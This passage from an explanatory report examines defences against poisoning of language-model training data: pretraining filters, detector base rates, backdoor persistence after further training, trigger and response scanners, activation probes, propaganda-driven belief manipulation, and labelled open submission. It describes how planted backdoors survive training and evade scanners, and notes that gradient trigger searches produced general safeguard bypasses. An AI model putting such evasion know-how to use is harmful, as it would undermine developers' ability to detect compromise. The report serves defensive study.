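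The classifier used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list had flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining data. They accepted losing harmless biology documents to avoid missing dangerous ones.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. On the dangerous subject, they did no better than chance when they had to assess possible answers without seeing them side by side. Their ignorance of the subject withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps.

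The filtered models could still use the missing facts when a prompt contained them, so the filter does not protect against retrieval. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Two other teams removed toxic text from training data and found that it was sometimes easier to get harmful answers from the resulting models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns a precise fact from a few documents but can develop a general tendency without them.

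A topic filter would be an awkward defence against propaganda because it would remove refutations along with lies. If a developer removed everything about American laboratories in Armenia, the model would have no training data on the subject and would depend on search, where Pravda pages have had little competition.

The agencies also suggest the opposite approach, adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. Their guidance predates Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data made little difference to a simple backdoor. Adding reliable text might work better against a false belief, though this is untested.

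### Why rare pages are hard to find

Even an accurate detector can remove far more ordinary pages than planted ones when planted pages are very rare. Suppose a crawl has 2 billion pages, about the size of a monthly Common Crawl release, and 1,000 of them are planted. A detector that catches 90% of planted pages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of ordinary ones would remove 900 planted pages and about 2 million ordinary ones.

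In general, the share of flagged pages that are really planted is

rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

where p is the share of all pages that are planted, r is the share of planted pages that the detector catches, and f is the share of innocent pages that it flags. Here p is 0.00005%, and the result is about 0.045%, or one planted page in every 2,200 flagged. Checking each flagged page for one minute would take more than 33,000 hours. For half of the flagged pages to be planted, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent page in 2.2 million.

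Losing 2 million pages may not bother the developer, since they are only 0.1% of the crawl and ordinary filters discard far more. The 100 planted pages that remain would also be too few to install the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Most of the harm falls on the people who wrote the innocent pages, particularly if the errors are concentrated. If the detector wrongly flagged 20% of 100,000 pages in a dialect it handled badly, those 20,000 pages would be only 1% of its mistakes and would barely affect the average error rate.

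A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If it were equally accurate, 810 planted pages and about 2,000 innocent ones would be flagged by both, few enough for people to check in a week or two. In practice, both detectors might wrongly flag the same unusual writing. A reliable list of propaganda sites avoids much of this problem because it identifies pages by the site they come from rather than by their text.

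### During and after training

In the training experiments, further clean training or instruction tuning weakened several planted behaviours. This suggests that DFRLab is too pessimistic when it writes that full retraining is the only remedy once harmful text has influenced a model's weights. But one gibberish backdoor survived later training almost intact, and a developer who doesn't know what was planted can't be sure it has gone.

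Scanners look for backdoors in a finished model. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as relying on access to the model's weights and a small set of clean data. People who only use a commercial chatbot therefore can't run them.

One scanner, BAIT, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to several ordinary prompts. With most tokens, the answers differ from prompt to prompt, but with a token that begins a planted response, the model tends to produce that same response every time, even without the trigger. The method needs a fixed response, so it would probably miss a backdoor that produces different gibberish each time.

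Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner can detect backdoors without being given the trigger or the response. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. In a harder test, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models that wrote insecure code. The tested models had at most 14 billion weights, so the results don't show whether the scanner works on much larger ones.

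Other searches have done worse. *ToxScreen* (2026) compares four ways of recovering a trigger. One ranks a list of candidate strings by how often they set off the harmful behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but it requires a list that includes the trigger. The other three construct a string by following the model's gradients (the directions in which small changes have the most effect). They never found the trigger, and instead produced strings that got around the safeguards in general.

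A developer may be able to detect a backdoor when it activates without finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also reports on probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In experiments with deliberately backdoored models, probes almost perfectly distinguished cases where the model was about to misbehave from normal ones. Training a model to behave well while researchers disturb its internal activity also helped remove backdoors whose triggers the researchers didn't know. Neither method is guaranteed to work on a new backdoor.

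Trigger searches cannot find belief manipulation, because it has no trigger. A developer has to ask the model about the subject and compare its answers with those of a model trained without the suspect text.

### Smaller developers and less-used languages

The agencies advise organisations that can't properly check web-crawled data to avoid it until a better system of trust exists. A large company can afford the checks or pay for other data. If universities and small firms followed this advice, fewer organisations would train models on web data. DFRLab considers small developers more exposed because they are more likely to rely on public archives and less likely to filter them rigorously.

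Sharing filtering tools and data would reduce the disadvantage. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code, and a well-checked public training set could serve many developers, although any mistake in it would reach all of them. Graf and colleagues add that an attacker can study a published pipeline more easily than a secret one. But publication also lets honest authors and independent researchers find mistakes that a company might never notice.

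Developers who work in less-used languages have fewer tools and less text. They also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia, according to Carlini and colleagues, so protecting its snapshots matters more to them than to the developers of Olmo 3. Yet the proposed waiting period depends on moderators, and small Wikipedias often have few of them.

Filtering out government outlets by list also affects some languages much more than others. By Li and colleagues' counts, removing all state media would take very little from an English training set but more than a sixth of the pages from a Uyghur one. A developer building a Uyghur set would have to either keep pages that teach the model the government's version of events or leave it with less text to learn Uyghur from.

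### Effects on well-meant text

The defences would also affect authors who are not trying to deceive anyone. The table applies some of these defences to the gibberish page, propaganda article, labelled novel and signed essay from the earlier comparison. Most entries are predictions, because the experiments did not use these texts.

| Defence | Gibberish page | Propaganda article | Labelled novel | Essay on eating animals |
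|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of propaganda sites | Keeps it | Removes it from known sites | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Quality classifier | Probably removes it | Probably keeps it | Hard to predict | Probably keeps it |
| Agreement across sites | Removes it | May keep it | Removes it | May remove it |
| Cap on each source | Keeps a small number | Reduces a large number | Reduces a large collection | Keeps it |
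| Machine rewriting | Destroys the trigger | Usually keeps the claims | Keeps the plot but changes the style | Usually keeps the argument |
| Filter for text about AI | Keeps it | Keeps it | Removes it | Keeps it |

The novel fares worse against filters than most openly labelled texts. A filter against stories of dangerous AI could remove it if its AI character faces a temptation, even if the character resists.

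Rules that favour claims repeated across many sites put minority views most at risk. Arguments against eating animals appear on fewer sites than recipes do, and a correct medical finding may appear on only one site at first. Filters for harmful language can also discriminate, and O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies of their cultural bias. A curator could lower the risk by penalising conduct, such as using false names or hidden triggers, rather than opinions. The accordion repairer and the essayist would both pass because neither hides anything.

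AI companies currently make these decisions mostly in private. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had said they filtered pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. The agencies would like developers to describe their filters and provide evidence that they work, which would let outsiders object to a filtering rule but not necessarily change it.

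Governments also have interests in what models learn. The joint guidance cites an American executive order that requires government AI to be free from "engineered social agendas". People will disagree about what that phrase covers. A campaigner for animals might apply it to the meat industry's advertising, while a farmer might apply it to the campaigner. Whoever interprets the rule will influence what models learn, just as authors do.

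### Open submission

Authors who want to influence models openly can submit their texts as a labelled collection. Silverbook did this with his novels, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh plan to do it with their best-scoring stories. A useful label would give the number of texts, their purpose, their author and any model that wrote them. A curator could then decide how much to include and at what stage of training.

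A digital signature would let the curator confirm that nobody had altered the collection since the author signed it. If problems appeared later, the developer could leave the whole collection out of the next model's training data.

However, a label records only what the author chooses to disclose. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested filters on planted examples submitted directly to a shared dataset, and most filters missed all of them. A developer would still have to check submissions, limit how much each person could contribute and test a model on the submissions before using them in a product.

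Open submission also favours organised groups that know how to approach an AI company. The accordion repairer will probably never hear of such a scheme, so developers would still need crawlers to collect advice from people like her.
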